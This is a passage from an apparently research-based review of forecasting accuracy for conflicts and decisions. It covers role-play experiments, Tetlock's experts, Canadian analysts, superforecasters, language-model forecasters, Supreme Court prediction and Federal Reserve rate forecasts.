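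Armstrong was one of the negotiators in the journal dispute and had confidently expected an agreement, which never came. Someone who describes a conflict after it has ended may unintentionally include the facts that turned out to matter. Such hints should help every method, but they might help role-players more, because role-players can act on them. The football dispute does not have this problem because Armstrong based the description on reports from before the negotiations. He also published a forecast in the Philadelphia Inquirer that there would be a strike, before it began.

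The method may also work less well when many parties are involved. Washington and Lee University in Virginia has held mock conventions since 1908 to predict presidential nominations, with students representing states and interest groups. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times.

The evidence for simulated interaction is stronger than that for structured analogies, because the gain in accuracy is larger and appears in every conflict tested. The method still needs a test by independent researchers on a few dozen live disputes. Running this test with human role-players would be expensive, since each dispute would need about ten groups.

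### Language models as role-players

Researchers could use language models to run hundreds of sessions cheaply, but a model's training data may include how an old conflict ended. Green's disguises kept most people from recognising the cases, but his papers name the real parties and describe the outcomes, and they have been public for about 20 years. A model that gets the CenturyTel takeover right may be repeating the answer from its training data.

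*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that asking models to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reproduce real ignorance. The study therefore used a conflict that began after the models' training had ended. It examined whether models could reason coherently about the crisis as it unfolded, which is closer to an analyst's work than to playing one of the parties.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared the decisions that six models made for governments in four training simulations with those of human players. Agreement with human players doesn't show what real governments would do. Under the instructions, a single model also chose the actions of all five governments in each round. That resembles role thinking more than simulated interaction, because no government has to deal with an independent opponent.

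*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland in which models play countries including Denmark, the United States and Russia. The design called for 3,840 games across eight models and three languages. The paper warns that the results reflect patterns in the training data about how these countries are expected to behave, not the psychology of their leaders. If so, the games may repeat the conventional wisdom that misled Green and Armstrong's experts.

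Working out the consequences of several parties' moves is also difficult. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which players give their armies orders at the same time. Even when GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given every player's orders, it predicted the exact next position only 40.5% of the time. A simple program that applied the orders literally scored 51.1%, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 65.1%. Prompting a powerful model may therefore not be enough, though training helps.

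Models might still forecast well, but the studies do not give an accuracy figure for them comparable to the students' 62%. Researchers could measure this by assigning each party in a live dispute to a separate model, recording the models' decisions before the real one is made, and repeating this for many disputes. They would also need to vary the models and the descriptions of the disputes. A hundred sessions with the same model are less informative than a hundred groups of different people, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

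## Track records of political experts, intelligence analysts and tournament forecasters

Green and Armstrong's participants forecast disguised conflicts that had already ended. Other researchers have scored forecasts of events in named countries, made before the outcomes were known. In a study of political experts that ran for about two decades, the average participant did only slightly better than chance, whereas Canadian intelligence analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 94% of their forecasts. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since the political experts answered a researcher's questions and the analysts wrote their own.

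### Tetlock's study of political experts

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political scientists, economists, journalists, intelligence analysts and others whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the number of forecasts as about 28,000, while *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives it as 82,361. The second figure is about three times the first, probably because many questions had three possible outcomes and the experts gave a probability for each.

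Tetlock asked the experts questions both inside and outside their own fields, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, or whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula. He compared their forecasts with random guesses, simple rules that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules. The statistical models did best. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that when there were three possible outcomes, the experts often did worse than someone who called all three equally likely.

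Tetlock scored the probabilities experts gave, so a well-informed but overconfident expert could score worse than someone who gave every outcome equal probability, even while picking the right outcome more than a third of the time. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, and the favourite happens half the time. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the expert scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, an average of 0.76. Equal probabilities always score 0.667. The expert would need to be right about 57% of the time to match that.

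Whether expertise helped depends on whom the experts are compared with. Tetlock's best-known finding is that specialists were hardly more accurate than "dilettantes". Gavin Leech points out in the discussion of *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review he wrote with Misha Yagudin, that the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock's book defines the word only in its last appendix. The finding therefore shows that specialising in a region adds little for someone who already knows a good deal about politics. Gardner and Tetlock think the benefits of knowledge level off at about the point reached by an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Armstrong reached a similar view in 1980, after reviewing about a dozen small studies.

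Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley were far less accurate than Tetlock's experts, and less accurate than random guessing. But in the eight-conflict experiment, students and specialists had almost the same hit rate. A likely reason is that Tetlock's experts could use what they knew about the real countries in his questions, while Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts so that specialists couldn't do this.

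### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their politics, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas and sources, and are more willing to say "maybe". The hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple rules too, though not by much.

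Part of the foxes' advantage came from changing their minds more. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have moved after a surprising result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 50%, the typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and the typical hedgehog to about 74%.

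When Tetlock encouraged the experts to consider more possibilities, more of the foxes gave probabilities that added up to over 100%, the same error that Tversky and Koehler had described.

These are correlations between overlapping groups, so they can't show that a hedgehog who learned to think like a fox would forecast better. Hedgehogs can also be useful as a group. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong, the average of their forecasts was close to the average of the foxes'. Individual hedgehogs made large errors, but in different directions. Tschoegl, who had forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A committed pessimist and a committed optimist help clients see that range, even if both are usually wrong.

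### Were the questions fair to the experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he argued that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". He thought they were too hard because Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found dumb. Caplan had already complained in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that leaving these out removed the subjects on which a field agrees, and that the results therefore apply only to controversial ones.

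The questions were too easy for the chimpanzee, meaning a random guesser, because Tetlock had already sorted the answers into sensible categories. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth, where the options did not include a million per cent. If the answers had been open, a random guesser would constantly have made mistakes of that kind, which an expert would never make.

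Caplan is right about the comparison with chance, which depends on how the researcher draws up the list of possible answers. His objection explains much less about why the experts lost to simple rules, or why specialists tied with dilettantes, because in each comparison both sides were scored on the same questions. Adding easy questions would have raised the experts' scores, but the answer to many easy questions is that nothing changes, and a rule that predicts no change would get those right too.

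His better evidence is that the students performed poorly. He describes this as the book's only major comparison of experts with laymen, and it refutes the popular conclusion that anybody's opinion about politics is as good as an expert's.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) later described another limitation of the study. The experts took part on condition that they stayed anonymous, and there were no public winners or losers, so the study measured how well experts forecast when little depends on their accuracy.

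### Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts forecast for a living and have to defend what they write. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave most forecasts a probability out of ten, such as 1 for "very unlikely" and 9 for "almost certain".

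The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts rather than explanations or statements about what would follow if something else happened. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of these. Two outside specialists were able to clearly determine the outcomes of 1,562. A few further exclusions left 1,514 forecasts.

These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Someone who knew only how often the events occurred overall, and gave that percentage every time, would have scored 0.240. The score breaks down as follows:

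Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The highest possible discrimination score equals the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate. The Canadian analysts scored 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, or 76%, while the best forecasters in Tetlock's study reached about 20% of the possible score. The Canadian analysts were also well calibrated. The probabilities they stated typically differed from the share of events that occurred by 12.7 percentage points.

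Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought likely happened even more often than they had said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes showed that a formula could correct much of this:

adjusted probability = fᵃ ÷ [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ],

where f is the original probability. With a set at 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%, and the typical gap falls to 4.2 points. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They also warn other agencies against copying the adjustment without first studying their own analysts.

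Senior analysts, usually those with more than four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. For a randomly chosen pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, the chance that the event that happened had been given the higher probability was 95.1% for senior analysts and 90.9% for junior ones. This is better evidence that experience helps than anything in the eight-conflict studies, but it comes from only 15 people. The significance test (p = 0.025) treats all the forecasts as independent, but a couple of weak juniors, or a habit of giving juniors the less predictable countries, could have produced the same gap.

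### Easy cases and accountability

The analysts may have mostly predicted things that were bound to happen. Mandel and Barnes give two examples, with the sensitive details removed. In one, analysts judged it very unlikely that two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. In the other, they judged it almost certain that distrust between a country and an armed or political group would prevent a stronger alliance. Both forecasts imply that little would change, even though one gives its event a low probability and the other a high one.

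This matters because the 76% figure is measured against the base rate. A hypothetical analyst might know only that things stay the same 95% of the time. If half of this analyst's forecasts gave a 10% chance that something would change, and the other half a 90% chance that something would continue, about half of the events, as worded, would occur. A forecaster who gave the base rate every time would therefore score 0.25. The analyst would score 0.05 and achieve 81% of the possible discrimination, with no insight into any particular case. The analyst's forecasts would also look underconfident, as the real ones did.

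The example shows that safe forecasts can produce excellent figures, though the Canadian analysts were surely not that ignorant. A better benchmark would be a rule that always predicts no change, like the simple rules that beat Tetlock's experts.

There is some evidence against the easy-question explanation. Outside experts rated the forecasts as easier or harder, and the chance of ranking a pair of events correctly was still 91.3% on the harder ones, compared with 96.6% on the easier ones. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these, after translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Mandel and Barnes also found that the key judgments, the conclusions that carry the most authority,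 were as accurate as the rest, even though analysts might be expected to put their safest and least interesting forecasts further down.

That makes it unlikely that trivial forecasts inflated the results. But a key judgment can be a prediction that a government will carry on as before, so the test does not rule out that forecasters scored well partly because little changed. A forecast of no change can still be valuable, because a minister who hears that a war is very unlikely can attend to something else.

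Vague forecasts could also have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, because the main results leave out the fifth of forecasts with numerical probabilities that had no clear outcome. Counting those as partly right, partly wrong or unknown raises the Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.090. Adding the forecasts without numerical probabilities, and treating each as 50%, gives 0.097.

Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains part of the pattern. The analysts had to justify their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that nobody would connect them with their mistakes. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, but these analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. One would expect this from people who feared the consequences of a confident mistake.

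Accountability also meant that a manager reviewed each forecast, and colleagues and other officials usually commented on it. The record therefore measures the organisation's accuracy and can't show how well an analyst would have done alone.

### The Good Judgment Project

In the US intelligence tournaments that began in 2011, the organisers chose the questions and every team answered the same ones, so no team could improve its score by choosing easier questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, won. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days. They beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

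The 86.2% is calculated differently from the hit rates that Green and Armstrong reported. It includes a new forecast for each day a question is open, so a question open for three months contributes about 90 forecasts. In the last few weeks, the answer is often fairly obvious.

The researchers attributed about 10% of the improvement to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training and 10% to teamwork or prediction markets. The largest gain, 35% over a simple average, came from the project's statistical formula, which gave some forecasters more weight than others and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The push makes sense when forecasters know different things. If five forecasters each say 70%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than 70%.

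*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy, alongside cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The participants already knew more about politics than most people. They resembled Tetlock's dilettantes more than his undergraduates, so their success doesn't show that people who know little about politics would forecast as well.

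Superforecasters, the top 2% in a given year, kept their lead the next year. If they had simply been lucky, they would have slipped back towards the average. In the second year, their average forecasts beat the targets that the organisers had set for the fourth. Some of this may be because the project put them in elite teams and gave them a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment. Finding superforecasters also takes thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions over several years, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016).

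The volunteers showed very little overconfidence, about as much as weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals. Tetlock's earlier experts had been clearly overconfident. The volunteers knew that every forecast would be scored and could see their results, whereas the earlier experts could largely ignore theirs.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

On 1 November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. He attributed the claim to a participant in the project. It spread widely, and writers often support it by citing an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament programme, and his colleagues.

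Ignatius can't have used the final version of the study as his source. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth of them had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, say they do not know what he saw. In the discussion of Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl says that somebody leaked early results to Ignatius.

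Goldstein and his colleagues compared two crowds. The first was intelligence staff who used a prediction market on the government's classified network. They traded with points instead of money, and the price of a contract served as the probability. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that this market received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime. The second crowd was the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who typed in their probabilities directly.

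The researchers tried about 20 ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The best was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence market, with a score of about 0.15 against 0.23. The difference between the two sets of published probabilities is real, but for three reasons it does not show that superforecasters are more accurate than analysts.

The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Like a 2017 paper by Mellers and others, Leech and Yagudin originally described the result as a win for superforecasters. They corrected this after a critic, Tim Oliver, objected and Good Judgment confirmed that no separate group of superforecasters had taken part in the comparison.

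The intelligence staff may not have been experts on the questions either. An analyst who specialises in the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble, and some participants probably treated the market as a game or a break from work. Ruhl argues that nobody can tell how much the market's prices reflected specialist opinion.

The biggest difficulty in comparing the volunteers with the intelligence market is that their forecasts were combined differently. The winning formula weighted volunteers by past accuracy and other factors, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. In a market, the people who bet the most have the most influence. Leech and Yagudin compared the intelligence market with other versions of the volunteers' forecasts, including the volunteers' own prediction market, and found that the volunteers had a much smaller advantage or none.

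| How the volunteers' forecasts were combined | Accuracy compared with the intelligence market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted and adjusted formula | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Average | Notably worse |

The 10% figure comes from *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article by Leech and Yagudin for IFP, a US think tank. This comparison is the fairest of the three because both crowds used a market. The formula might also have improved the intelligence staff's forecasts, but nobody has shown by how much.

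Oliver was not persuaded that the formula explains the gap. Goldstein and his colleagues had suggested other causes, including the gift cards the project gave its volunteers as rewards and a tendency to trust information more because it is secret. The data can't separate these causes. The researchers picked the best of 20 methods afterwards, but this is a smaller problem than it seems because several of the others were within 2% of it.

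The scoring rule may have favoured the volunteers, who had been rewarded under it while the intelligence staff had not. The rule averages a forecaster's errors over the days a question is open, and then over all the questions. Suppose the question is whether a government will act within 100 days. The first day's forecast counts for a tenth of the score on that question if the government acts on day 10, but only a hundredth if it never acts. Underestimating the chance of action therefore worsens the score more than overestimating it, so forecasters can improve their expected score by giving higher probabilities than they believe.

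Good Judgment has argued indirectly that superforecasters would probably have beaten the intelligence market. The following year, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the formula that had beaten the intelligence market. The argument assumes that the formula was equally good in both years, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that there is no direct comparison. The best summary is that a well-designed system with good volunteers beat a less well-designed one with intelligence staff. Governments can use that result to choose between systems, but it is weak evidence about which people are better forecasters.

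### Markets, reports and specialists

Most analysts write reports rather than trade on markets, and Samotin and colleagues note that the intelligence market was more accurate than the reports. But the reports rarely contain numbers, so researchers had to ask readers to translate the text into probabilities. According to Leech and Yagudin, Mandel showed in 2019 that the reports' scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. The reports scored better when the reader was a better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.98 across what seems to have been only five readers. The comparison with the market may therefore have measured the readers' skill as much as the analysts'. The 2014 Canadian study avoids this problem because the analysts supplied the numbers themselves.

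The US market closed in 2020 when its funding ran out. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it. When Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the lack of interest in the market, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics and 48% mentioned doubts about its accuracy or a lack of awareness of it.

The cleanest comparison of specialists with experienced forecasters used 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts' average, and people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. IFP cites this result as a reason to train experts in forecasting. The 3% gap is much smaller than the 30% reported in the newspaper, though the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

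### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have quickly caught up with human crowds. In 2022, Zou and colleagues found that language models were far less accurate than people, though they improved with more data and larger models. In July 2025, Lu reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that the best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but were still significantly less accurate than a group of experts. The title indicates that these were experts in forecasting rather than in the subjects of the questions.

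This comparison needs some caution because Lu writes that the models "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. The models Lu tested are also well over a year old, so the result is better evidence of how fast AI systems have improved than of how they compare with top forecasters today.

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes a test that collects new questions every day from nine sources and scores the forecasts once the answers are known, so models can't pass it by remembering past events. Members of the public and superforecasters answered a sample of the questions, which allows models to be compared with both groups. The sources include statistical series as well as prediction markets and forecasting sites. A model that is good at extending trends, as simple rules were in Tetlock's study, could therefore do well overall and still be poor at predicting what a government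 will decide.

### Why the results differ from the laboratory

Tournament volunteers and Canadian analysts appear far more accurate than the specialists who were right about 32% of the time on the eight conflicts. Some of the difference comes from the questions. Each of the eight conflicts had several possible outcomes, and something was about to happen. A typical tournament question had a deadline but no such imminent event, and analysts' reports often cover situations that will last. Forecasters can often be right about such questions by expecting little to change.

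The volunteers and analysts also knew who the parties were. Their published results mostly describe combined or reviewed forecasts, whereas Green and Armstrong scored each person's answer separately. Combining forecasts well can improve accuracy more than training or teamwork, as the Good Judgment Project found.

The laboratory results may still be a fair guide to a harder task, in which one person has to predict how an unfamiliar dispute will end. Tetlock's experts come closest to that situation outside the laboratory, since they also worked alone and considered three outcomes. Their accuracy was also close to chance.

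### Government decisions and other events

These records mix decisions with events that nobody decides. The tournament questions included the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* also mentions a question about the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Tetlock's questions covered inflation, elections and wars. Mandel and Barnes divided the forecasts they studied by difficulty, importance and time frame, but did not separate decisions from other events.

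Government decisions can be hard to separate from the behavior of crowds. Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian in 2011 who wants to join a protest but will be safe only if many others go too. A large crowd might bring down the government, or frighten it into ordering soldiers to shoot. The soldiers might refuse if they think the protesters are winning. The order to shoot would be a government decision, but it would depend on choices by millions of people who are all guessing what the others will do. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said that analysts had long known about the pressures in such countries but could not predict what would set them off.

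Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was much more clearly the decision of one government, and intelligence agencies forecast it better than Metaculus users did. IFP reports that US intelligence agencies described the risk of invasion as notable from early December 2021 and later as very high. Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

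Secret information is probably more useful for forecasting a decision like this than for most tournament questions. A government that plans an invasion has to move troops and give orders, and an intelligence agency may detect both, whereas no intercept will reveal next month's oil price. This could reconcile the agencies' success in Ukraine with the claim, in the same column by Ignatius, that secret intercepts don't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. But Ukraine is only one case, and a famous one, so it is a poor guide to how often the agencies are right.

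The Good Judgment Project's data are public, so researchers could answer this more systematically by sorting its questions into government decisions and other events and scoring the volunteers on each. They would also need to score a rule that always predicts no change, since most governments do not start a war or sign a treaty in any given three months. If the volunteers beat that rule by less on government decisions than on other events, that would support the argument that strategic choices are unusually hard to predict.

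## Forecasts of repeated decisions by courts, central banks and firms

The US Supreme Court decides dozens of cases a year, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets its interest rate about eight times a year. This gives forecasters a record of past decisions to work from, and one-off conflicts have no comparable record. In one year of Supreme Court cases, a simple statistical model based on past decisions predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, while legal experts predicted 59%. Forecasts of the Fed's decisions are far more accurate than either, mainly because the Fed tells people what it intends to do.

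### Legal experts against a simple model

Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, tried to predict the outcome of every case the Court heard in the term beginning in October 2002. The Court normally either affirms or reverses a lower court's decision, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers collected all the forecasts before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyers.

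According to the same team's *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), the 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert forecast only cases in their own field and could read anything they liked.

The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, its subject, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build classification trees, which are sequences of simple questions that end in a prediction. Two trees predicted whether the decision would be unanimous. If neither predicted a unanimous decision, nine more trees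 predicted the justices' individual votes.

The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, for example, predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal ruling. Two cases that term concerned the use of race in university admissions, one at a law school and one for undergraduates. The six facts were the same in both cases, so the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse each time. It was right about the undergraduate case and wrong about the law school case. A lawyer could have read how the two admissions schemes differed, but the model did not have that information.

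The model nevertheless predicted the outcome correctly in 51 of 68 cases (75%), while the experts were right in 101 of 171 forecasts (59%). On individual justices' votes they were about equally accurate, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. The outcome of a close case depends on one or two justices, so a forecaster can predict eight of nine votes correctly and still name the wrong winner. The experts did well on the most liberal and most conservative justices but badly on those in the centre, and worst on O'Connor.

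The size of the model's lead is less certain than the headline figures suggest. A majority vote of the experts on each case would have been right about 65% of the time, ten points below the model, and a gap of that size over 68 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The team also had to correct the forecasts it first posted for the model, because a programming error had made them differ from what the model's trees implied. The project is good evidence that specialists did not beat a model that took no account of the law, but weaker evidence that the model was better.

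The experts did better than the model on cases about what the researchers called judicial power, which were mostly narrow questions of procedure. In one such case, about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight such cases, but the result makes sense because they probably depended on the wording of statutes and on precedents that the experts had read.

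In most other cases, the experts may have paid too little attention to the general record of past decisions. Large majorities of them said that the appeals court and the identity of the parties had not been important to their forecasts, although these made up half of the model's information. Lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases, whereas the model gave all 628 the same weight. Its method was an example of what Kahneman called the outside view, and it used real frequencies, which Green and Armstrong's students had to imagine.

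### Crowds and newer models

A simpler rule than the model's is to always predict that the Court will reverse. The justices choose which cases to hear and tend to pick those in which they suspect a mistake. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, put the long-run share of reversals at 63%, so in a typical term the rule would have beaten the 2002 experts, who were right 59% of the time.

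Katz and his co-authors studied FantasySCOTUS, a free online league that Blackman, a law professor, founded in 2009. Players predict each justice's vote and can change their predictions until the decision comes out, long after oral argument. Over six terms, 7,284 people predicted 425 cases. A simple majority of players was right 66.4% of the time, barely better than always predicting reversal.

The researchers then tried 277,201 ways of combining the predictions. The best was right 80.8% of the time. It used only the 22 players with the best records among those who had already predicted at least five cases, and gave more weight to those at the top. That figure exaggerates what anyone could have achieved at the time, because the best of so many methods was picked afterwards. The average across the methods is a fairer guide. It beat the always-reverse rule by 9.5 percentage points, which puts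 it at about 74%.

The table compares these results with figures for the 2024 term from Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*.

| Forecast | Terms | Outcomes right | Always predicting reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, individually | 2002 | 59% | not reported |
| Six-fact model | 2002 | 75% | not reported |
| FantasySCOTUS, simple majority | 2011–2016 | 66% | 65% |
| FantasySCOTUS, average method | 2011–2016 | 74% | 65% |
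| Six-fact model, retrained | 2024 | 72% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS, published crowd figure | 2024 | 76% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 2024 | 82% | 73% |

The league's crowd had done better in some earlier terms. *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog where Blackman reports the results, gives the crowd's accuracy as 81%, 75% and 83% for the three terms before 2024. Without the share of reversals in each term, it is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the players' judgment. In 2024 the crowd beat the always-reverse rule by only about three percentage points.

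Stiglitz trained a language model on court filings, transcripts and votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The model was six percentage points more accurate than the crowd on case outcomes, although it had to make its forecasts at the end of oral argument. The term had fewer than 60 cases, so that lead amounts to only about three cases. On individual votes, the crowd was more accurate, with 81% correct against the model's 74%.

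The model's probabilities were also informative. Its Brier score for individual votes was 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. About 65% of the votes that term were to reverse, and a forecaster who put the chance of a vote to reverse at 65% every time would have scored about 0.23.

General-purpose language models have had more mixed results. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but much of their success with individual votes came from predicting that justices would vote with their usual allies. They predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

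None of these studies compares experts with novices. The 2002 project had no novices, and the published crowd figures mix lawyers with everyone else. *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, an early post by Blackman, mentions that many of the top players were not lawyers. The winner for the 2024 term was a political science student from Russia who had no legal training but had listened to every oral argument since 2022. This shows that a law degree is not essential, but it is little evidence about novices in general, because the student was the best of hundreds of players and was hardly a novice after listening to so many arguments.

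### What oral argument gives away

The student explained his method in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). He listened for friendly questions, because justices may press both sides but seldom help the side they plan to vote against. Stiglitz tested whether oral argument helps predict votes by training one version of the model with the transcripts and one without. The transcripts made the model considerably more accurate, mostly for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor. They hardly helped for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

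The questions justices ask at a hearing can be misleading hints about how they will vote. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, describes a case about police requests for the location records of every phone near a crime. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the requests. The Court then ruled six to three that obtaining the defendant's records was a search under the Constitution, a result that one later account called somewhat surprising.

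Court cases are also harder to forecast than the number of past decisions might suggest, because the easy ones tend to settle before trial. If both sides expect the same result, settling saves them the cost of a trial. The economists Priest and Klein argued that the disputes left for judges are therefore close to even. Stiglitz's results largely fit this argument, since most of the model's probabilities of reversal were a little above 50% and few cases looked hopeless from the start.

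### Interest-rate decisions

The Fed's rate-setting committee meets on dates it publishes in advance, whether or not the decision is difficult, so no such filter applies to interest rates. The committee usually leaves the rate unchanged or moves it by a quarter or half of a percentage point.

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) examined forecasts from Kalshi, a US prediction market. For every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the outcome that traders thought most likely the day before was the one that occurred. About 150 days ahead, the market's average error was very similar to that of professional forecasters in a survey by the New York Fed. Both members of the public and professional trading firms trade on Kalshi, so this doesn't compare amateurs with experts.

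Markets used to predict the Fed's rate decisions less accurately. Until February 1994 the Fed did not announce these decisions after its meetings, so traders had to work them out from its dealings in the money market. Swanson's *Federal Reserve Transparency and Financial Market Forecasts of Short-Term Interest Rates* found that markets and private forecasters got better at predicting the Fed's rate several months ahead from the late 1980s, as the Fed became more open. The Cleveland Fed's *FOMC Communications and the Predictability of Near-Term Policy Decisions* (2006) also found an improvement, especially two to three months ahead.

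Openness may not be the only thing that makes central banks predictable, since a bank that changes its rate gradually is easier to predict even if it announces nothing. Middeldorp (2011), in *FOMC Communication Policy and the Accuracy of Fed Funds Futures*, came closer to isolating the effect of communication by separating three periods of reform. He measured the error in futures prices, which reflect the interest rate traders expect, after correcting for the extra return they demand for taking risks.

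Reforms in the early 1990s, starting with more accessible minutes, reduced errors in forecasts up to five months ahead. In 1999 the committee began to announce straight after each meeting which way it was leaning, which had no measurable effect. The greatest improvement came after August 2003, when it began to give explicit guidance, such as saying it could keep policy loose for "a considerable period". Speeches and testimony to Congress also reduced errors in short-term forecasts.

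The failure of the 1999 reform suggests that a signal must have a definite meaning. William Poole, a regional Fed president, said that many on the committee thought markets had overreacted to the announced leanings. In 2000 the committee replaced them with a statement about risks to the economy, which it did not intend as a sign of future decisions. Middeldorp's before-and-after comparison could still reflect other changes in the economy, but it is more informative than a single comparison of the secretive Fed with the open one.

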